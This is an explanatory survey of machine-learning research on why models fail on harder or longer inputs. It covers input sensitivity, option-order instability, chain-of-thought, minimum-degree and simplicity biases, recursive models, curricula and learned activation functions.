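Unfamiliar wording can make an easy type of problem look hard. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) tested twelve models on related problems from two classes: P, for which fast methods exist, and NP-complete, for which no fast method is known. AI agents then repeatedly rewrote the problems to make them harder for models. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on the P problems and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete ones, narrowing the gap between the classes from 24.6 to 14.5 points. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from familiar textbook phrasing. Because the rewriting was adversarial, ordinary rewording should lower accuracy less.

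The effects of typing errors give some support to the link with task sensitivity. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors did the most harm on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the least on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. An arithmetic problem usually states each fact once, so a damaged word can remove something essential, while a passage may repeat the same information. But guesses on yes-or-no questions are right about half the time, which also limits how far accuracy can fall on BoolQ.

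### Option order and the unsure model

A much-cited form of instability occurs in answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked six models the same questions with the options in normal and reversed order. They measured each model's fluctuation rate, the share of questions on which its choice changed. They also tested the effects of changing the option letters and the option order separately.

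Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, four of the six models gave answers that fluctuated more in subjects where they were less accurate. These were PaLM 2, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 and the largest LLaMA 2, all now obsolete. The trend was weak in the two smaller LLaMA 2 models. Wei and colleagues suggest that models are more confident on easier questions, so their answers change less easily.

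Their explanation shows why the correlation is weak evidence about task sensitivity. Suppose a model reliably knows a share k of the answers to four-option questions. On the rest it guesses at random, and it guesses afresh when the order changes. A guess is wrong three times in four, and two independent guesses differ three times in four, so

error rate = fluctuation rate = ¾ × (1 − k).

Subjects that the model has learned less about will then show more errors and more fluctuation, even if every question is equally sensitive to changes in its content. Gemini Pro came close to this on MMLU as a whole, with an error rate of 35.6% and a fluctuation rate of 36.3% when the order was reversed. GPT-3.5's rates were 40.6% and 28.8%, which suggests that many of its wrong answers were stable.

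A model's answers can also fluctuate because it favours one position. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, the smallest LLaMA 2 model changed its answer to every question when the options swapped places but the letters stayed fixed. A model that always chose the same letter would produce this result regardless of the question.

Conversely, a model can be consistently wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate economics exam cut accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the models' answers remained consistent over five rounds of testing. Researchers could reduce the confound by comparing questions on which a model is equally confident. They could also ask each question several times in the same order and count only the extra variation that appears when the order changes.

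### Answering without written steps

The idea that sensitive problems are hard is most likely to hold when a model must answer immediately. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three open models with and without written steps. When answering arithmetic problems directly, the models could write at most 32 tokens, too few for much working. The table gives the results on GSM8K for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B.

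| Calculation steps in the problem | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, so 7.1% is a single correct answer. The pattern was similar on MATH, where direct accuracy fell from 45.5% to 15.4% as the number of equations rose, while accuracy with written steps stayed between 82% and 89%. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the advantage of written steps, because the advantage was about as large on a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers. On two multiple-choice tests that mostly require knowledge, written steps added at most 4.6 points.

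These are small models from 2024. Larger and newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems with no written reasoning. Its score rose to 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, before the answer.

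The decline with extra steps fits the sensitivity account, because each step adds decisive words. It fits equally well with a second account, in which difficulty depends on how many operations must happen in order. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) develops the second account, arguing that filler lets a model do more work in parallel but not in sequence, so filler can replace written steps only when the parts of a task don't depend on each other's results.

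Two tasks could separate the two accounts. In one, a model must give the last digit of the sum of 100 numbers. All 100 numbers matter, but the model can add them in any order. In the other, it gets a list of 100 people, each with the name of the next person to visit, and must say where a chain of ten visits ends. Changing any of the ten entries on the route can change the answer, but the other 90 don't affect it. The sum is far more sensitive, while the chain requires more steps that must be done in order. If sensitivity is the main obstacle to direct answers, models should do worse on the sum.

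### What sensitivity can tell when a model writes its steps

When a model writes out intermediate steps, a problem's difficulty is less closely tied to the sensitivity of the whole problem. Hahn and Rofin's scratchpad theorem shows that each step can depend on only a few symbols even when the final answer depends on all of them. Kurtulush found nearly flat accuracy with written steps, which is consistent with this.

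Task sensitivity still indicates how many chances a model has to make a mistake that spoils the result. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, it will get all of seven steps right in 93% of attempts (0.99^7). That is close to the figure for the longest GSM8K problems. With 100 steps it would be 37%, so small error rates matter more on longer inputs.

Writing out steps doesn't remove instability, however. In the typing-error experiments, GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate on clean text with and without its reasoning mode. With reasoning on, keyboard errors lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points, the largest drop among the leading models.

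For a model that writes out its working, the sensitivity of the hardest single step probably predicts difficulty better than the sensitivity of the whole problem. Changing almost any digit of two 20-digit numbers changes their product, yet each step of long multiplication involves only a few digits. Difficulty then depends on whether the model has learned a way to divide the problem into small steps, which sensitivity does not measure. The reasoning model o1-mini writes long solutions, but its score still fell by 16 points when small edits to the problems made a different method necessary.

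## Which rule holds on longer and harder inputs?

When the training data contain only easy inputs, the network's preference among the rules that fit them decides its answers on the hard ones.

### A bit that never changes

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies an extreme version of this problem, in which a network is trained on every input in one region and none outside it. For example, if bits are written as +1 and −1 and the intended rule is x₁x₂, but x₁ is +1 in every training example, then the rule x₂ fits the training data just as well. The two rules give opposite answers whenever x₁ is −1.

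Abbe and colleagues predict that many networks learn the minimum-degree fit. Among the functions that fit the training data, this is the one with the least Fourier-Walsh weight at the highest degree, with ties broken at the next degree down. Here x₁x₂ has all its weight at degree 2 and x₂ has none there, so x₂ is the minimum-degree fit.

A voting example shows how odd the result can be. Three people vote, the majority wins, and in the training data voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. The minimum-degree fit is

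½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃),

which is right on all the training cases. If voters 1 and 2 do both vote −1, it reduces to 2x₃ − 1, so the third voter outvotes the other two.

The preference for low-degree rules is easy to explain in a network with n inputs and a very large number of random intermediate units, where training adjusts only the output weights. Random units respond weakly to products of many bits, so producing a product of k bits takes squared output weights of the order of n^k. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, and x₁x₂ needs squared weights about n times as large as x₂ does. Abbe and colleagues proved that these networks approach the minimum-degree fit as n grows, provided the rule depends on a fixed number of bits and the activation function is suitable. The preference does not always hold with ReLU units. When x₀ never changed, a random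 ReLU network gave x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients.

There is no such proof for transformers, but in experiments on 15-bit inputs they came very close to the minimum-degree fit. The most informative target was a sum of 15 products, each of three neighbouring bits on a ring. Abbe and colleagues left out all inputs on which the first three bits were all −1. The transformer learned the other 14 products but replaced x₀x₁x₂ with terms of lower degree. It did so even though the intended rule is more regular and probably has a shorter description, since a single formula covers all 15 products.

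Other designs followed the minimum-degree rule less closely. If x₁ never changes, any fit to x₁x₂ that uses only these two bits has the form

(1 − α)x₂ + αx₁x₂,

where α measures how much of the intended rule leaks through. On the unseen inputs this equals (1 − 2α)x₂, while the right answer is −x₂, so the sign is wrong unless α exceeds one half. Fully connected networks with four intermediate layers learned mixtures of this kind, and large learning rates could increase the leak.

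Abbe and colleagues also tested transformers with one-way attention, which most language models use. Without position codes, the average α was 0.55 for one arrangement of the two relevant bits among the 16, 0.47 for another and at most 0.15 for the remaining six. With position codes, it never exceeded 0.17. A transformer almost recovered the parity of four bits, one of them frozen, when the input contained only those bits, but with a few irrelevant bits added, it again learned the minimum-degree fit.

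Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these tests in *Making Transformers Logical*. For the parity of two bits, they withheld from training the case where both are −1. The minimum-degree fit to the other three cases is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 on the withheld case instead of +1. Over five runs, ordinary transformers scored 100% on the cases they had seen and 0% on the missing one. On the majority of three bits, they averaged 60% on the missing cases, but results varied widely between runs. An attention mask that showed the network which bits to combine raised both scores on missing cases to 100%, so the architecture can express the intended rules, although the mask supplies part of the answer.

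### Short strings and long ones

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) applies minimum degree to generalization across input lengths. The paper treats a short string as a long one whose later bits are all fixed at +1. If a formula that fits the training data uses one of those later bits, replacing that bit with +1 gives another fit with a lower degree profile. The minimum-degree fit therefore ignores every position beyond the training length, so it must fail on longer inputs for any rule that uses those positions, including PARITY and MAJORITY.

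That prediction is too pessimistic for transformers. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) reports that transformers trained on short inputs have generalized to longer ones on some algorithmic tasks, though apparently not on most. One likely reason for the successes is that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about early positions can carry over to later ones.

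A preference for short descriptions can also fail on longer strings. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the example of a rule that accepts strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings fits the training data perfectly, and it can be shorter than a rule that compares two counts. A learner that picks the shortest fit would then choose the list and reject 000111.

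Longer training strings put the list at a disadvantage, because the list grows while the general rule stays the same length. With strings of up to 20 symbols, ten qualify, and writing them out takes 110 symbols instead of six.

### Context that should not matter

Yang and colleagues mainly study a model that writes out its working. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), the model must solve subproblems like double(2), and each answer depends only on the subproblem itself. An ordinary model sees the whole written trace at every step, while a recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) had proposed this design in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* to save context. They proved that every computable problem can be split into subtasks that each need exponentially less context. In the later paper, Yang and colleagues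 ask whether hiding the rest of the trace also changes which rule the model learns.

When the test problems resemble the training problems, hiding the trace should make little difference. Yang and colleagues prove that a full-trace transformer can reconstruct the relevant context and apply the same rule with a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more weights, so its error bound is worse by about a constant factor. In their experiments, the recursive model needed fewer examples, but the full-trace model caught up.

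Their theorem about unfamiliar inputs applies to a learned rule that fits all the training traces and has a shorter description than any fitting rule that reads only the relevant context. Such a rule must depend on irrelevant context in at least one training trace, which it answers correctly in full but wrongly once everything except the relevant context is removed.

To prove this, suppose the learned rule never changed its answer in this way. Then it would still fit every training example when given only the relevant context. It would therefore be a fitting rule that reads only the relevant context, but shorter than the shortest such rule, which is impossible.

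The argument holds for any measure of description length, however training found the rule, but it doesn't show that real networks find such shortcuts. It suggests a partial remedy, which is to include every subproblem in the training set both on its own and inside a longer trace. No rule that fits this data can be shorter than the shortest context-only rule, though a tie could still lead the learner to a rule that uses the surrounding text.

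To test the idea, Yang and colleagues trained two six-layer transformers of about 10 million weights on the same arithmetic expressions, with all results taken modulo 10. Training traces had at most 595 tokens. Both models were at least 99.6% accurate on new expressions within that limit, but behaved very differently on expressions with longer traces.

| Length of the full trace, in tokens | Recursive model | Full-trace model |
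|---|---|---|
| 595–744 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 744–893 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 893–1,190 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,190–1,488 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 1,488–1,785 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 1,785–2,975 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 2,975 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The full-trace model was soon no better than guessing a digit, which would be right 10% of the time. The recursive model's accuracy dropped in the last row partly because some of its separate contexts were longer than 115 tokens, the longest it was trained on. On expressions where every context stayed within that length, it scored 85.0%.

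These figures are weaker evidence for shortcuts than they look. Both models learned a separate code for each position in the text, and training on traces of about 600 tokens leaves the codes for much later positions untrained. A full-trace model could fail at those positions even if it had learned the right computation. Position numbering restarts in each of the recursive model's contexts, so that model mostly uses positions it was trained on. Yang and colleagues say that the errors on longer traces don't show what the model learned.

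They ran a similar test on depth, training on expressions with at most ten levels of nested subproblems. On deeper expressions, the full-trace model became steadily less accurate, while the recursive model, whose contexts were never longer than in training, stayed accurate. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* reports that larger, general-purpose language models also do poorly on deeply nested logic, even after fine-tuning and with long written reasoning, because small errors spread through the chain. He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, reduced the loss at unseen depths by having one model find a solvable subexpression and another replace it with its value.

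The best evidence that the full-trace model learns shortcuts comes from six tests in which Yang and colleagues planted one. In the first, a deeply nested expression returns a value z. The outer expression computes z⁴ and adds a second number, which in training is always z − z⁴, so the answer is always z. Working modulo 10, if z is 3, then z⁴ is 1, the second number is 2, and the answer is 3. A model given the full trace can copy z instead of computing the sum. The recursive model is given only the 1, which could also have come from a z of 1, 7 or 9.

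At test time the second number was random. If it is 5, the right answer in this example is 6, but copying still gives 3. The full-trace model answered with z on 92.7% of 300 test expressions and was right on 7.0%, while the recursive model was right on 87.3%. In another test, the shortcut depended on whether the final answer was at an odd or even position in the trace, and the full-trace model followed it 90.3% of the time. Across all six tests, the full-trace model's accuracy fell from at least 99.7% on the training distribution to between 0.3% and 14.7%, while the recursive model's was between 86.0% and 99.7%.

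Untrained position codes can't easily explain these errors, because the wrong answers matched the planted shortcut so often. But Yang and colleagues chose shortcuts available only to the full-trace model, and they left out variants in which the recursive model could learn the shortcut too. The tests show that a model will use such a shortcut when the shortcut always works in training, but they don't measure how often ordinary training data contain one.

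### A rule before its exceptions

People make the same kind of mistake when the easy cases come first. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad, where the bugs had three features with two forms each. One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the eight possible bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. With each feature coded as a bit, the rule alone has an average sensitivity of 1, and the rule with its two exceptions has 2.

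One group saw no exceptions in the first of five blocks. The share of exceptions then rose in equal steps to half of the trials in the last block. In the second block, 87.5% of this group followed the bare rule and misclassified the exceptions. They could not have learned from the first block which version of the rule was correct, because both versions classify the six ordinary bugs the same way.

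Rubruck and colleagues also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of bugs. After the block without exceptions, the networks' accuracy on exceptions dropped to about 22%, below the 50% that guessing would give, because the networks had applied the bare rule to the missing cases. The networks' results closely resemble people's partly because the researchers had tuned the networks' learning rate and internal noise to match the human learning curves.

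The gradual order worked well once exceptions arrived. In the final test, 65.3% of the people trained this way followed the full rule, compared with 44.4% of those who saw a constant mixture and 19.4% of those who saw exceptions become rarer. The ranking was the same for networks, at 51.4%, 41.3% and 29.2%. The gradual order improved networks' accuracy on exceptions under 34 of the 35 settings that Rubruck and colleagues tried.

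Learners' earlier training also mattered. In a second experiment with 1,027 people, some first practised a task with a one-feature rule and others a task that combined two features. In the last training block, the gradual order raised the share who followed the full rule from 41.7% to 78.8% after the one-feature task, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after the two-feature task. Rubruck and colleagues propose that learning a simple rule makes people ignore the other features, and that bringing exceptions back gradually helps to undo this.

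Abbe and colleagues had found a similar benefit for parity. A fully connected network failed to learn the parity of 30 bits even with 100,000 examples in mixed order, but it succeeded when training began with strings that contained few −1s and gradually added strings with more. Learning a simple rule first can therefore help a network learn a complex one, as long as the harder cases eventually appear in training.

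### When easy examples are enough

Suppose a learner always picks the shortest rule that fits. It will be right on all harder inputs if the intended rule is the shortest fit, which requires the easy data to contain a counterexample to every shorter rule that differs from it. Chen and colleagues, building on a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, show that long enough training strings always achieve this. Only finitely many rules are shorter than the intended one, and each wrong one fails on some string. Take the shortest such string for each of them. Once the training data include all strings up to the length of the longest of these, no shorter rival is left. (Rivals of equal length need the same treatment.)

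How long the training examples must be depends on the kind of rule. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a finite automaton with c states, a learner that prefers the fewest states can identify the rule from all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols. For example, the rule "accept if the number of 1s is a multiple of ten" needs ten states, so all strings of up to 18 symbols, about half a million, are enough. Strings of up to nine symbols are not enough, however many the learner sees. None of them contains ten 1s, so "accept if there are no 1s" fits every example and needs only two states, but it wrongly rejects a string of ten 1s.

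No such formula exists for context-free grammars, which can describe richer rules such as nested brackets or equal numbers of zeros and ones. A sufficient length exists for each grammar, but no program can calculate one from the grammar's size alone, because that would make it possible to decide whether any two grammars describe the same strings, which no program can do. People who train a model on easy cases of such a rule therefore have no general way to tell whether their cases are hard enough.

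The conditions also depend on the kind of simplicity the network is biased towards. PARITY needs only two states, so the formula gives a length of two. Training on the empty string and the six strings of one or two bits is enough for a learner biased towards few states to compute PARITY correctly at every length. The minimum-degree learner, trained on the same seven strings, gets PARITY wrong once a third bit affects the answer.

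For transformers, the relevant measure of simplicity may be program length in a language built from operations they perform easily. Chen and colleagues describe a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that transformers generalise to longer inputs when the rule has a short program in one such language, RASP-L. Abbe and colleagues point to an experiment where every input bit was relevant and transformers learned something other than the minimum-degree fit, possibly the shortest RASP-L program. They regard such cases as exceptional.

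*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers that store numbers with fixed precision agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on all longer ones. A transformer that fits complete data up to that length has therefore learned the rule, even without a preference for simplicity, provided some transformer of the kind considered can compute the rule. This requires a label for every string up to that length, which is far more than people could provide unless the length is short.

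Real training only partly meets these conditions. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give direct answers to multi-part tasks. Accuracy was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of problem but collapsed on unfamiliar ones, even with more than ten million training examples.

Longer training can move a model away from the rule that works on longer inputs. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tracked how well transformers handled texts longer than those in training. With weight decay, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at about 44,000 steps, and the score on a long-text benchmark was 55% higher, though it later fell to almost half. Musat's theorem gives a reason to expect small weights to favour short programs. If they did so here, the short program they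 favoured suited the training length but not longer texts.

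## Can the bias be changed to suit the task?

How a network handles harder inputs depends heavily on which rules it prefers, so being able to choose that preference would be useful. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that researchers already choose it, mostly without meaning to. In their view, each network design favours functions of a certain complexity, and popular designs favour simple ones because researchers kept the components that worked on the data they cared about. Other designs could favour complex functions, which some tasks require.

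### Which components make a network simple

Teney and colleagues gave random weights to small fully connected networks that take two numbers and return one. They computed each network's output on an evenly spaced 64 × 64 grid of inputs, which gives a greyscale picture of its function. They measured the picture's complexity by the average frequency of its component waves, the average degree of its component polynomials, and how well a Lempel-Ziv method compresses it. The three measures agreed closely.

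| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low complexity at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU units (a smooth version of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine units | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalization | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Keep complexity low at any depth |
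| Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does | Raises complexity, even with ReLU |
| Number of units per layer | None |

This is compatible with Hahn and Rofin's analysis, in which layer normalization acts as an amplifier, because it amplifies strongly only at finely tuned weights, which random draws almost never produce.

ReLU networks keep their bias when the weights grow because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by ten also multiplies its output by ten. If all the weights and constants in a layer grow tenfold, the layer's output therefore grows tenfold but keeps its shape. A tanh unit's output is almost a straight line for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, but if the weights grow a hundredfold, the same stretch becomes a sudden jump from −1 to 1. Further layers combine these jumps into increasingly complex functions. This is why Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias of tanh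 networks by enlarging their initial weights. The argument doesn't explain why ReLU networks stay simple when layers are added, which Teney and colleagues observed in simulations but did not derive.

Weight size matters after initialization too, because training makes some weights much larger. Teney and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels, then shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The ReLU networks then computed simple functions again, but the tanh, Gaussian and sine networks still computed more complex functions than before training. ReLU networks therefore seem to encode a complex function in the exact arrangement of their weights, while the other networks seem to encode it partly in the sizes of the weights.

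The researchers tested whether some tasks need a more complex bias by labelling lists of whole numbers according to the remainder when their sum is divided by M. The label was 1 if the remainder was at most M/2, so it changed more often as M fell from 10 to 7 to 4. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three values of M but generalised only when M was 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised for all three once the researchers multiplied the input to every unit by a suitable constant, which acts like enlarging the weights. The best constant was larger for smaller M. Networks with other activation functions failed whatever the constant, so the right level of complexity is not enough for a network to generalise.

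The same constant affected which rule a network learned from images that showed a digit beside a grey band, where the band's brightness also indicated the digit. Networks with a small constant relied on the band. Networks recognised the digit itself best at an intermediate value, and less well at larger values.

Removing the bias altogether does not solve the problem. Teney and colleagues built a network that favours no frequency over any other and trained it on part of the photograph. It reproduced the training pixels perfectly but filled in the rest with what looked like noise.

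### Learning an activation function for each dataset

If the activation function largely sets the bias, a computer can search for a function that suits a given dataset. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, a later paper by Teney's group, describes a four-step search for fully connected networks.

1. Describe the activation function by its height at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines.
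2. Give a network new random weights and train them on part of the training data, with the activation function fixed.
3. Adjust the heights to reduce the network's error on the rest of the training data, then return to step 2.
4. After many rounds, freeze the function and use it to train a new network in the ordinary way.

The new random weights in each round prevent the function from adapting to one particular network.

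For image classification, the search improved little on existing activation functions. When it started from a ReLU, it ended with a function very like a GELU, which suggests that researchers had already found a good function for this task by trial and error. The results were different for regression, where the network had to predict the class number as a quantity.

| Images | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with a function learned for that dataset |
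|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Clothing | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| House numbers | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.1% | 22.6% |

Regression requires a more rapidly varying function than classification here because the class numbers are arbitrary. In CIFAR-10, cars are class 1 and trucks are class 9, so the output must change greatly between two similar-looking objects. Networks that computed more complex functions were more accurate at regression, but not at classification. A function learned for one dataset could reduce accuracy on another. The one learned on CIFAR-10 cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 57.6%.

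On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap. Giving each column its own learned function worked best, probably because a small change can matter much more in one column, such as the day of the week, than in another. But the best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some of them ReLU was already close to it.

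The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. Average accuracy on new inputs was 19.9% with ReLU, 54.0% with activation functions learned for single tasks, and 61.5% with one activation function learned on all the tasks together.

To test shortcuts, the researchers used images that combined a digit with a photograph, like those of Shah and colleagues, and ReLU networks again relied on the digit. Networks with a learned activation function relied more on the photograph, but were still less accurate than networks trained without the digit as a clue. With long training, they went back to relying mostly on the digit.

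Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, extended the search to transformers, replacing both the GELU and the exponential function inside attention. On addition and nested arithmetic, the new designs learned two to three times as fast. Most helped only on the task they were designed for, and many did worse than a standard transformer on others. The gains on English text and code were small, but carried over better from one dataset to another. A general-purpose model has to do both kinds of task, and Teney and colleagues leave open whether one design could suit them all.

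### Image models under several kinds of shift

The best strength of the bias can also depend on how the test data differ from the training data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* examines CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. In the ResNet-based versions, the researchers replaced the ReLU with a smoother function controlled by β. A β of 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and lower values are meant to strengthen the bias. They then trained the models further on each dataset. The table gives scores for ResNet-50.

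| β | CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets | Wildlife photographs from new cameras | Damaged images | Images altered by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90.74 | 27.41 | 79.70 | 41.21 |
| 0.9 | 91.04 | 27.01 | 79.45 | 40.68 |
| 0.8 | 91.79 | 28.02 | 81.25 | 28.07 |
| 0.7 | 92.05 | not reported | 78.63 | 26.59 |

The attack in the last column, PGD, repeatedly makes tiny changes to the pixels in whichever direction most increases the model's error. A stronger bias gained 1.3 points on the CIFAR-10 tests but lost 14.6 points against this attack. Tuning β on the CIFAR-10 tests alone would therefore have made the model much easier to fool.

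The smaller differences are less reliable. In a vision transformer, the researchers adjusted layer normalization instead, and the score on wildlife photographs from new cameras rose by about two points whether they strengthened or weakened the bias.

It is also uncertain whether β affected the models' preference for simple functions. The study measures the bias by how sensitive a model is to coarse image detail compared with fine detail. For ResNet-50, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.39 as β fell from 1 to 0.7. The ratio describes the image detail a model responds to rather than the complexity of its function. An earlier measure, based on how much the output varies between images, stayed at about 0.31. The researchers regard this as a weakness of the older measure, but it could also mean that the models' functions were about as complex as before and relied on different parts of the image.

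### Changing the data instead of the network

Redesigning a large language model is expensive, so some researchers try to change what it learns by changing its training data. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, first studied sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that steers the model towards flat solutions by computing each step from the gradient at a nearby point where the error is higher. They proved that, in a simplified transformer, SAM spreads early learning time more evenly over strong and weak features than gradient descent does, which they call a lower simplicity bias.

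The proved effect is slight. By their formulas, a feature half as strong as another still takes more than four times as long to get through the early phase under either method. They also use "simplicity" differently from Hahn and Rofin. Hahn and Rofin prove that flat solutions have low sensitivity, so SAM could strengthen a bias towards low sensitivity while weakening the preference for features that are quick to learn.

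SAM is too slow for most language models, so Gangavarapu and colleagues looked for a faster way to promote slow-to-learn features. They trained a small model, Pythia-70M, for a third of one pass through 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions. They recorded its error on each problem at five points and sorted the problems into two groups by how the error developed. They then added extra copies of the higher-error group, about 38% of the problems, to the training data of larger models and tested those models on six mathematics benchmarks.

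| Model | Average accuracy, original data | Average accuracy, hard problems repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Phi2-2.7B | 56.5% | 58.0% |

Extra training alone does not explain the gains. Repeating the same number of easy problems lowered Qwen's accuracy to 53.0% and Llama's to 26.6%, and repeating randomly chosen ones changed accuracy little. But Gangavarapu and colleagues measured only accuracy in these models, so the results don't show that simplicity bias fell. "Hard" here means slow for a small model to learn, and each of these problems came with a solution.

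A weaker simplicity bias also has drawbacks. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed the training algorithm Muon in simplified networks. They found that it learns faster than gradient descent partly because it doesn't build up from simple solutions to complex ones. In their experiments, networks trained with Muon had trouble finding structure shared across tasks, and may have been more likely to pick up misleading features.

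Data can also prepare a model before its main training. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models of up to 1.3 billion weights improved when they were first trained on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms. These sequences made up only 0.1–0.3% of the training data.

### Choosing a bias without labels for the hard cases

All these methods need some way to tell which bias is best. If several settings do equally well on easy problems, testing them on more easy problems won't show which is best. The experiment with digits and photographs solved this by using labelled images in which only the photograph was informative, so the researchers already knew which clue they wanted the network to use. Researchers don't have a set of images like this when people can't label the hard cases reliably.

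Choosing the strength of the bias takes far fewer labels than training a network. Suppose there are ten candidate strengths. By a standard bound, about 1,200 randomly chosen hard cases with correct labels are enough to measure the accuracy at all ten to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. An organisation might pay experts to label that many.

Wrong labels make this much harder. If 40% of the labels on yes-or-no questions are wrong at random, a network that is right 90% of the time agrees with 58% of the labels, and one that is right 70% of the time agrees with 54%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 4, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many cases. If people instead make the same mistakes as the shortcut, the shortcut will score best no matter how many cases they label.

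Researchers can tune a network's bias on cases slightly harder than the training data, instead of on the hardest ones. For a copying task in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney and colleagues trained the weights on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols, tuned the activation functions on sequences of up to 15, and tested on 16 to 20. The tuned design copied the test sequences more accurately than the original, but still made errors. This approach assumes that whatever helps just beyond the training range also helps further out.

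Artificial problems with known answers are another substitute. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) had language models propose activation functions and scored them on simple mathematical functions outside the range of the training inputs. One proposal, a GELU with a small ripple, scored 88.7% on a benchmark that tests algorithms on larger inputs than in training, compared with 86.2% for ReLU, and was also slightly better than ReLU on ImageNet. The search also produced a function, which the researchers call "turbulent", that fitted the peculiarities of the artificial problems. Its error on those problems was less than a third of ReLU's, but it did worse than ReLU on the larger algorithm problems and reached only 61.0% on ImageNet, compared with 73.5% for ReLU.

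Marty and colleagues found that more data moved networks towards the intended rule in one test and away from it in another. A bias chosen in a small trial may therefore not suit a full training run.

Researchers can gather some evidence without a label for the hard problem. A scratchpad can divide the problem into steps that people can check. Researchers can also give a model one of those steps on its own and compare its answer with the one it gave in the full problem, since irrelevant surrounding text should make no difference. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Researchers could then prefer the setting that produces the fewest contradictions. A model that always gives the same answer would produce no contradictions, so they would still have to check accuracy on easy problems.
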